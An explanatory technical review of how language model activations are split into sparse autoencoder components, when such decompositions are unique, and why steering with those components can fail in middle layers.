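# Additive Decompositions of Language Model Representations and the Reliability of Steering with Them

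## How a representation is split into components and edited

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden representations or activations, that encode information about the text so far. An additive decomposition writes one of these lists as a weighted sum of component vectors, ideally with one component for each concept present. Researchers use such decompositions to find out what a model represents. Many also hope to control models with them, for example by lowering the weight of a component that represents flattery to make the model flatter less. Steering means changing a model's output by editing its hidden representations while it runs.

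Reading a representation requires only a correct account of what it contains, but steering also depends on how the rest of the network processes the edited representation.

### From text to logits

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms that much later work has adopted. The model first looks up a vector for each token. Each layer then computes updates from the current vectors and adds them to those vectors. The layer does this with attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes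 each token's vector separately. The running vector for a token is called its residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the token's first vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The choice of coordinates is arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that connect to it to match, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may involve all of the coordinates at once.

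Even tens of thousands of dimensions are few compared with the number of neurons that pass their results through them. A feedforward network typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

### The decomposition

The formula at the centre of this subject is

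h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e

Here h is the hidden representation of one token at one layer, and the vector b is an offset that is the same for every text. Each dᵢ is a component, a fixed direction that usually has length one, and the n components together form the dictionary. The coefficient aᵢ is the amount of component i in h. It varies from token to token and is zero for most components most of the time. The error e is the part of h that the sum doesn't capture, and it also varies with the token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use the same formula with an "approximately equal" sign in place of e, and note that it is an ordinary matrix factorisation with a long history.

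The formula has little content on its own, because a large enough set of vectors can add up to any h, usually in many ways. The next section covers the conditions under which only one decomposition is possible. The linear representation hypothesis gives the formula content by claiming that models represent concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, properties such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" have particular directions, and the coefficients record the degree to which the text has each property.

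There may well be more concepts to represent than dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Using overlapping directions to store more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so a strong presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, since they seldom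 occur together. If language models store concepts in this way, a dictionary with only as many components as dimensions is too small to give each concept its own component, which is why researchers train dictionaries several times, or hundreds of times, larger.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds components

Researchers usually find the components with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a language model's representations. The SAE has two stages, which are trained together with a single loss.

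The encoder computes the coefficients. For each component it has a learned vector uᵢ and a learned offset tᵢ, and it sets

aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h + tᵢ)

The dot product measures how well h matches uᵢ, and the maximum sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the representation from the coefficients:

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ

The difference h − ĥ is the error e of the decomposition. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make the following quantity small on average:

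‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many or large coefficients, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the first. At zero, training does not favour using few components, but a very large value drives nearly every coefficient to zero and makes the reconstruction poor. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its component. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the components, without changing the reconstruction. Other designs penalise the number of active components, or keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

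*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three unit-length directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The encoder takes the dot product of the representation with each direction, adds no offset, and sets negative results to zero. If the representation is 2d₁, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and the reconstruction is exact even though three concepts share two dimensions. If the representation is d₁ + d₂, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The encoder then finds the right two components but gives each half its proper coefficient, so half of the representation is left in the error. If all three components are present equally, they sum to zero, and no method can tell from the representation whether all of them are present or none are.

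Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 components. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million components on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 components were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the representations. About 65 per cent of the components in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

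An SAE feature is a component learned in this way, together with the encoder rule that sets its coefficient. Training doesn't produce a description of the feature, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a short description, called its label.

### Three edits

Let g be the rest of the network, from the edited layer up to the logits. An edit that replaces the representation h with h′ changes the next-token logits by g(h′) − g(h). All three common edits change h along a single direction.

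The simplest adds a multiple of a component:

h′ = h + m dᵢ

The number m is the steering strength, and a negative m steers in the opposite direction. Steering adds the same amount whether or not the component was already active.

A second edit, often called clamping, fixes the coefficient at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. They run the encoder, compute the error e, replace aᵢ by c, run the decoder, and add e back. Everything except component i cancels, and what remains is

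h′ = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

If the error were not restored, the edit would also delete everything the dictionary failed to capture, up to 35 per cent of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, and any change in the output might come from that loss. Clamping differs from plain addition because the size of the change varies from token to token and is smaller where the component is already close to c. Where the component is inactive, the two edits are the same. Researchers often set c far above any value that ordinary text produces. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the best-known case, in which clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum led the model to identify itself as the bridge.

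Ablation is clamping at zero:

h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ

Ablation removes what the component contributed and does nothing where the component was inactive. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, uses ablation because it has no strength setting to tune. That makes ablation a cleaner experiment than the other two edits but a narrower one, since it can only show what a component was doing on inputs where it was active.

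### Steering vectors from contrasting examples

A researcher who already knows which behaviour to change can build a steering vector without a dictionary, by subtracting representations of texts that lack the behaviour from those of texts that show it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) does this with a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate".

One pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended contrast, so later methods average over many. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question, for example, tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. The researchers append the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting correction), record the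 representation at that letter, and do the same with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference over all the questions:

v = average of [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

The two texts in a pair are the same up to the answer letter, so subtracting their representations removes most of what is specific to the question. The texts don't have to be paired, however. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as the mean representation over one set of texts, such as harmful requests, minus the mean over a contrasting set, such as harmless requests.

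The vector is then added to the representation: h′ = h + m v. Studies differ in the layer and token positions they edit, so two reports of "steering with a component" may describe rather different interventions. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models, and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped SAE features at every token, including those in the prompt.

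### Five tests of a reliable edit

A striking change in one conversation is weak evidence that a component gives dependable control. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) proposes criteria for any method of adapting a language model, including reliability, generalization, specificity and composability. The five tests below are similar, but they also cover two things specific to components, the label and the strength.

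1. *Accuracy*: the output changes as the label says. Templeton and colleagues treat this as a separate claim from the claim that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. A label written from activating texts supports only the latter.

2. *Generality*: the edit works across prompts. Averages can conceal failures here, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also counts the share of inputs on which steering moves the logits the wrong way. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes vectors built from one kind of prompt and tries them on summaries and emails.

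3. *Proportionality*: the effect grows in step with the strength, without reversals or sudden jumps. Checking this takes a whole range of strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses seven, from −1.5 to 1.5, and plots the average response at each.

4. *Selectivity*: little else changes, and the text stays fluent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how far an edit shifts the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Fluency needs its own check, because Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse and had to restrict their range.

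5. *Additivity*: several edits made together have the effect that one would expect from each alone. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers seldom measure this directly.

An edit can pass one test and fail another. A strong edit may put the right topic into every answer but ruin the grammar, and a weak one may do no damage only because it has almost no effect. Shi and colleagues therefore want steering studies to report the intended effect over a range of strengths, along with the effects on behaviour that should stay the same and any general loss of ability.

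All five concern g, the part of the network after the edit. The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder contains only h and its reconstruction, and Bricken and colleagues state that their training doesn't use a component's effects on the output. They do list predictable changes in behaviour among the benefits of a good decomposition, but their definition of "good" requires, among other things, that each component's effects on later layers make sense and agree with its label. A sum can closely match every representation without meeting that requirement. Does a decomposition that is correct as a description, with the right components and coefficients, guarantee any of the five?

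## When an additive decomposition is valid

A decomposition can be correct in several senses, some more informative about the model than others. The least demanding is exactness, which any set of vectors that spans the space can achieve for every representation. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 random vectors will almost certainly span the space, and solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients for any text. We learn nothing about the model from this decomposition, because the vectors were chosen without reference to it.

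A decomposition can be exact whether its components are concepts or mixtures of concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. But a representation with 3 units of "cat" and 1 unit of "car" also consists of exactly 2 units of "cat + car" and 1 unit of "cat − car".

A valid decomposition must therefore also have a small error with few active components and be unique. Each of its components must have a single meaning and play a role in the model's own computation.

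### Small error and few active components

Learned dictionaries are rarely exact, so researchers measure how much of the representation the sum leaves out. A small error is informative only if most coefficients have to be zero. A set of 4,096 random vectors gives no error, but nearly all 4,096 coefficients are nonzero for every text. If a dictionary can rebuild each representation from a few dozen components, it reflects some regularity in the data.

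Sparsity also has a trivial solution. A dictionary with one component for every representation in the data set rebuilds each of them exactly from a single component, but it only lists the data. The dictionary must therefore be much smaller than the data set. In the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) credits Leo Gao with noticing this trivial solution.

An example in two dimensions shows what sparsity can and can't settle. Take three components and one representation:

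d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, h = (1, 1)

Two exact decompositions are

h = d₁ + d₂ and h = √2 d₃

Infinitely many other decompositions mix these two. Choosing the decomposition with the fewest components gives √2 d₃. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder's loss is also lower for √2 d₃, because its coefficient is about 1.41, while the coefficients in the two-component decomposition sum to 2.

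Whether this is the right answer depends on the model. Smith imagines one that represents each coloured shape as the sum of a colour and a shape, with three of each. Six components are enough to describe every object, and each object needs two of them. A larger autoencoder may instead learn nine components, one for each coloured shape, so that each object needs only one. If d₁ stands for "red" and d₂ for "circle", then d₃ is the "red circle" component, and using it alone is sparser even though the model built h from the other two. Ablating d₃ to remove redness from the output would not affect red squares.

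### When a sparse sum is the only one

Under some conditions, no other equally sparse decomposition exists. These conditions depend on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when multiplied by some set of nonzero coefficients. In the example, any two components are independent, but d₁ + d₂ − √2 d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

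*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the mathematics and gives the main theorem. If h is a sum of k components, and k is less than half the spark, then every other decomposition of h uses more than k components.

To prove this, suppose that h is a sum of k components and also, with different coefficients, a sum of l components. Subtracting one sum from the other gives a combination that equals zero and involves at most k + l components. By definition, the number of components in such a combination is at least the spark, so k + l ≥ spark. If k is less than half the spark, l must be more than half of it.

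Half the spark is 1.5 in the example, so the theorem covers only sums of one component. By the theorem, √2 d₃ is the only way to write (1, 1) with a single component. The vector (2, 1) can't be written with a single component, but it equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃. Both sums have two components, so counting components doesn't determine which to choose.

For random dictionaries in n dimensions, the spark is almost certainly n + 1, the highest possible value. In 4,096 dimensions, the theorem then covers sums of up to 2,048 components, far more than the roughly 300 active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. But training doesn't produce random dictionaries. If a dictionary contains "red", "circle" and a third component that is exactly their sum, its spark is at most 3, whatever else it contains.

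Nor can researchers simply compute the spark of a large dictionary. The problem is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. A cheaper test uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different components of length one. Bruckstein and colleagues show that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a sum of k components is the sparsest possible if

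k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This test is much weaker. When a dictionary has many more components than dimensions, μ can't fall much below 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions, the test therefore covers at most about 32 components, and covering 300 would take roughly 360,000 dimensions. A decomposition that fails the test may still be unique, since the spark may be far higher than the bound.

The sparsest sum may be hard to find even when it is unique, since the search is NP-hard in general. When the coherence condition holds, however, two practical methods find it. One minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the other adds components one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most. A sparse autoencoder's encoder uses neither method, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that it may be too simple to find the sparse solutions that the theory covers.

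### Recovering an unknown dictionary

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. For language models, researchers have to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients from the representations. These are identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from the trivial changes of reordering the components or making a component longer and its coefficients smaller to match.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which the dictionary is identifiable. Every representation must be an exact sum of at most k of the m components, no two different such sums may give the same vector (equivalently, the dictionary's spark must exceed 2k), and there must be enough varied samples. Any dictionary of m components that reconstructs all the samples, using at most k components for each, is then the same as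 the original up to the order and scaling of the components.

When k is 1, each representation is a multiple of one component, so m samples, one for each component, reveal the whole dictionary. A rival dictionary must also represent each sample as a multiple of one of its own components. It can't use the same component for two samples, because those samples would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out.

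Larger values of k may require far more data. Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k components are enough, with probability one. For a dictionary of 1,000 components with ten active at a time, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem doesn't show that all of them are necessary.

Real text doesn't contain every combination of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If they also occur in fixed proportions, a single component along their sum fits every representation perfectly. This is a problem for steering, which often aims to change one concept without changing the others that usually occur with it.

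*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the uniqueness result to alternative dictionaries of other sizes. It assumes that each representation is an exact sum of at most K of M components, with no negative coefficients, and that no combination of up to 2K components comes close to cancelling out. It also assumes that every set of K components occurs together in the data, with coefficients in many different proportions. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can describe the data with fewer than K components per text, and any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K components for some texts.

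Smith's example of coloured shapes shows why richness matters. If "red" and "circle" are each either fully present or absent, all red circles have the same representation, so one component can replace the two. But if the amounts of red and circle varied independently, their representations would fill a region of the plane, and no single component could cover it.

Autoencoders are usually too small to hold every component, and they always leave some error. Peng and colleagues prove that such an autoencoder should still recover the most common components first, provided that its sparsity is suitable and that, for every pair of components, the data contain texts with each one but not the other. They report signs of this pattern in two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. Garfinkle and Hillar had already shown, in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*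 (2019), that some or all components can sometimes be recovered from noisy data, even if the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large.

According to these theorems, the components are unique if the representations are sparse sums, but a good fit doesn't establish that the representations are sparse sums. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their own theorem could count against this premise, because autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn different components.

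### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

Even when true components exist, training may not find them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simplified autoencoder. Its encoder and decoder share the same vectors, and it has no offsets or sparsity penalty. Each true concept is absent with probability S, independently of the others. The components overlap as they do in toy models of superposition, where they form opposite pairs or polygons.

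Cui and colleagues prove that the true components minimise the autoencoder's loss in this setting. The coefficients can be wrong all the same. In one of their examples, the components are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0, −1)

and the true coefficients are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Most of d₂ and d₃ cancels out, which leaves h = (0.5, 0.2). The encoder returns the coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These rebuild h exactly, and with fewer components than the model used. Yet the strongest concept now looks weaker than the first, and the third has vanished. No better encoder could fix this, because h itself doesn't record how much cancelled out. The spark of this dictionary is only 2, so the uniqueness theorem covers no sums at all.

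The problem disappears when concepts are extremely rare. As S approaches 1, almost every representation contains at most one component, so no other component is present to cancel it. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the autoencoder recovers the true components and their coefficients. If it has exactly as many components as there are concepts, no other solution is as good. The proof assumes that no two components have a positive dot product. Cui and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 20-dimensional vectors built from 200 artificial concepts. As the concepts became rarer, each learned component was activated by fewer of them on average.

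Large language models have hundreds of components active at a time, rather than just one. Cui and colleagues conclude that full separation is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity", and that researchers should treat sparse autoencoders as a tool for approximation. The impossibility claim goes further than the proofs, which cover one simple design and, outside the extreme limit, a particular arrangement of components. Directions nearly at right angles in thousands of dimensions cancel much less than an opposite pair does. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Tang and others, that only the true components minimise an approximate form of the loss. The approximation holds when the concepts are sparse enough. Still, the example of the opposite pair shows that a perfect, sparse reconstruction can misstate what a representation contains.

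### One meaning, and a role in the model

A component can be mathematically unique without meaning anything to a person. Smith separates the claim that models represent things as directions from the assumption of monosemanticity, that each direction stands for one understandable concept. For example, a program may need a variable that counts how often it has repeated a step, even though the variable matches nothing in the input or output. A language model could have similar components, and a label based on the texts that activate them would not describe their function.

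It is also unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a single concept, or each breed could be a concept with its own component. A component may also match its concept only partly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the component is active, from sensitivity, the chance that the component is active when the concept is present. A component that responds only to Arabic text, but misses half of it, has high specificity and low sensitivity. Ablating it would not change how the model processes the half it misses.

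The conditions so far concern only h and the texts that produce it, so a component could meet all of them even if later layers did not use it. Smith argues, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may change with context. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found components that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these components seemed to represent something narrower when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly across a whole data set.

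Researchers have to look beyond h to find out what the model uses. Engels, Michaud and colleagues did this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for concepts that form a cycle, such as the days of the week. They grouped the components of a sparse autoencoder and found that some groups trace out circles. They then moved the model's hidden representation along a circle during modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around (four days after Friday is Tuesday), and the model's answers changed predictably. Another approach, mentioned by Cui and colleagues, is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of the representation, so that it favours components that affect the output.

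### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The uniqueness theorems assume that a model builds its representations as sums, an assumption researchers usually justify with the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Much of the work it reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. But the term covers several claims, few of which concern editing.

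Elhage and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two properties. *Decomposability* means that a representation consists of features that one can understand independently, because the meaning of each doesn't depend on the values of the others. *Linearity* means that each feature has a direction, and that a representation with several features is the weighted sum of their directions. Linearity applies only to the step from features to representation, so the computation that determines which features are present in a text can be arbitrarily complicated.

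Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in *Circuits Updates* that this definition had run together two claims: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the latter more important and breaks it into two rules:

- *Composition as addition*: when several features are present, the representation contains the sum of their vectors.
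- *Intensity as scaling*: a stronger or more certain feature has a longer vector in the same direction. If a text is probably about Monday but ambiguous, the Monday vector is shorter.

Weekdays arranged in a circle can satisfy both rules, since each day has its own direction and its vector can be longer or shorter. Hewitt (2026) uses steering experiments to dispute both rules in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

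Smith distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the claim that all features are directions, including the weekday circles and a recurrent network that stores a token's position as a distance from the centre. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because evidence about one concept in one model doesn't carry over to other concepts or models. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the concept someone wants to steer has a direction.

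Whether an additive decomposition appears valid can also depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate the model's representations with a flat boundary, distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the probes instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

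A successful probe shows less than it may seem to. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three properties that people call linear. *Separability* means that a flat boundary divides representations with the concept from those without it. *Consistent directions* means that changing only this concept always moves the representation along the same line, though perhaps by different amounts. *Additivity* means that it always adds exactly the same vector. Suppose that two English sentences have the representations (0, 0) and (0, 5). Their French translations could lie in any of these positions:

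| Property | French translations | Change from English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Separability only | (1, 0) and (1, 8) | (1, 0) and (1, 3) |
| Consistent directions | (1, 0) and (3, 5) | (1, 0) and (3, 0) |
| Additivity | (1, 0) and (1, 5) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |

A vertical line halfway between 0 and 1 separates the languages in every row, so a probe would always score perfectly. But in the top row, no single direction turns English into French.

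Directions can also be consistent within one kind of input but differ between kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models on the change from two to three, shown as dots, fingers, spheres or handwritten digits. Within each kind of image, every model had a direction that was more consistent than chance. A direction from one kind matched the changes in another better than chance in only 47 per cent of cases. If language models behave similarly, a vector built from one type of prompt may be wrong for another.

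*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists orthogonality and linear independence of feature directions as two further properties that would help steering. A dictionary with more components than dimensions cannot have either property as a whole, but the paper adds that satisfying them partially is often enough.

Angles between vectors may not be a property of the model. Rotating a model's representation space leaves its behavior unchanged if the weights that follow undo the rotation, and Elhage and colleagues observe that the same holds for multiplying word vectors by any invertible matrix. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves sums and linear dependence, and therefore the spark, but it can change angles and mutual coherence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ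 in their criterion for when two representations are the same.

Nearly all of these versions describe the representations that a model produces from ordinary inputs. Decomposability, Olah's two rules, the weak and strong forms, separability and consistent directions do not specify what happens after an edit. Exact additivity does, but only for one edit of one size, and only if it holds exactly. Adding the right vector to the representation of an English sentence then gives the representation of its French translation.

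One version of the hypothesis does make a claim about editing. Lee and colleagues report that Park and others divided the hypothesis into three claims about pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The subspace claim is that the differences between the paired words all lie in a shared subspace. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a steering vector changes the concept. Park and others link the three claims through a way of measuring angles called the causal inner product. But their theory applies only to the last layer, where only one matrix and the softmax remain, and researchers often steer in the middle of the network.

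## What a valid decomposition implies about an edit

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves that adding a direction at a model's last layer changes one concept without changing others. The subspace, measurement and intervention claims described above come from the paper's three definitions of a concept direction. The proof is short, and following it shows which steps fail in the middle of the network.

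### A guarantee at the last layer

At the last layer, the logit of a word y is the dot product h · w(y), where w(y) is a fixed vector for that word. Softmax divides every word's score by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (w(queen) − w(king))

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are a pair for the concept male → female, and so are "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without changing the other. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English → French and English → Russian are not causally separable.

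A concept can then have a direction in three senses:

- *Subspace*: for every pair, the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector q.
- *Measurement*: the log-odds of each pair equal α(h · q), where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A linear probe with weights q can therefore read the concept from h.
- *Intervention*: adding a vector s to h changes the odds for this concept but not for any separable one.

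Measurement follows from subspace, by putting αq in place of the difference between the word vectors. For intervention, the starting point is pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". These give different odds for the target concept but agree on every separable one, and s is the direction that all such pairs share. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that s · q is positive for the target concept and zero for every separable concept. Adding m s therefore has these effects:

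change in log [P(queen) / P(king)] = m α (s · q_gender) > 0

change in log [P(roi) / P(king)] = m α′ (s · q_language) = 0

The gender odds change in proportion to the edit's strength, by the same amount in every text, and the language odds don't change. The effects of two such edits add up. If the assumptions hold and only log-odds within pairs matter, the edit passes all five tests.

The vectors q and s are generally different. It is easy to get q from word pairs, but s is harder to get because contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. The causal inner product gives a way to compute s from q. It measures angles using a matrix M, chosen so that the q vectors of separable concepts are at right angles. Setting s = M q_gender then works for gender, because s · q_language = q_gender · M q_language = 0. The full proof also needs enough separable concepts for their directions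 to span the space. Park, Choe and Veitch take M to be the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, assuming that knowing a random vocabulary word's value on one concept reveals little about its value on a separable one. They acknowledge that other choices of M would also satisfy their theorem.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For every concept except thing → part, the differences between paired words lined up with a shared direction much better than differences between random words did. For the context "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely, and "king" dropped out of the top five. The edit also had a small effect on capitalisation. "Queen" was more likely than "queen" before the edit but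 less likely at higher strengths. Under the theorem, their ratio should have stayed fixed, because capitalisation is separable from gender.

Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, but this is weaker support than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that such orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", including where it should not, and Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. However, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues on theoretical grounds that next-token training by gradient descent itself promotes linear representations and can make independent concepts almost orthogonal.

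An edit can also raise a word's log-odds within its pair while lowering its probability. Suppose that "king", "queen" and "friend" are equally likely, and that an edit changes their logits by −1, +1 and +2. The odds of "queen" against "king" rise from 1 to 7.4, as intended. But the probability of "friend" rises from 33 to 71 per cent, and that of "queen" falls from 33 to 26 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, because "friend" has no counterpart of the other gender.

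Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, observed leaks of this kind in Gemma-3-4B. They steered it from plain verbs towards third-person forms by adding a probe's weights, and at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to". Their alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps Δh, each of which solves

C(h) Δh = ε p

where p is the probe, ε is a small number, and C(h) is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This disturbed unrelated words less. It also means that the best direction to move in depends on h, even at the last layer.

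### The effect of an edit in a middle layer

Studies of real models tend to find that steering works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't apply there.

Let g again be the rest of the network, from the edited layer to the logits. If g is smooth near h, a Taylor expansion gives

g(h + m d) − g(h) ≈ m J(h) d

The Jacobian J(h) has one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of h. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate of h. For larger edits, the exact change in the logits is m times the average of J d along the straight path from h to h + m d.

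At the last layer, J is the final matrix, apart from a normalisation step, and is the same for every text. In a middle layer, J depends on all of h and on the representations of other tokens that later attention brings in. Adding the same component at the same strength can therefore have a different effect in every text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the same approximation and concludes that a component's effect is stable only if J(h)d keeps its direction across contexts.

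None of the conditions for a valid decomposition constrains J in this way. Suppose that

h = a d₁ + b d₂

exactly, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal and have length one. Let a be the amount of praise in a film review, and let b be 1 if the praise is negated ("not a good film") and 0 otherwise. A later unit computes a(b − 0.5) and adds the result to the logit of "disappointed". Both components have a clear meaning, and the model uses both. If a and b vary enough in the data, the decomposition is also unique.

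Adding m d₁ changes the unit's output by

(a + m)(b − 0.5) − a(b − 0.5) = m(b − 0.5)

The edit makes "disappointed" less likely when b = 0 and more likely when b = 1. If nine reviews in ten contain no negation, the average change is −0.4m, which looks like a dependable effect even though the change has the wrong sign in one review in ten.

This edit passes the test of proportionality, since the change in each text is exactly proportional to m, but it fails the tests of generality and additivity. Starting from a = b = 0, adding d₁ alone changes the output by −0.5 and adding d₂ alone changes nothing, but adding both changes it by +0.5.

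Products of this kind are common in transformers. Attention multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the text, and the feedforward networks of many recent models multiply two functions of their input. The example shows that a component can behave this badly even when the decomposition is correct, not that most components do. For steering to be reliable, J(h)d must also stay nearly the same across the relevant texts and along the path of the edit. Researchers can check this for a given set of texts, because J(h)d is easy to compute.

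### Overlapping components

Even if all later computation were linear, components that are not orthogonal would interfere. Let d₁ and d₂ have length one and a dot product of 0.3, and let a later unit measure d₂ by taking its dot product with h. Adding 5d₁ to h raises that dot product by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If the coefficient of d₂ is normally about 1, the unit responds as if the concept d₂ represents were strongly present.

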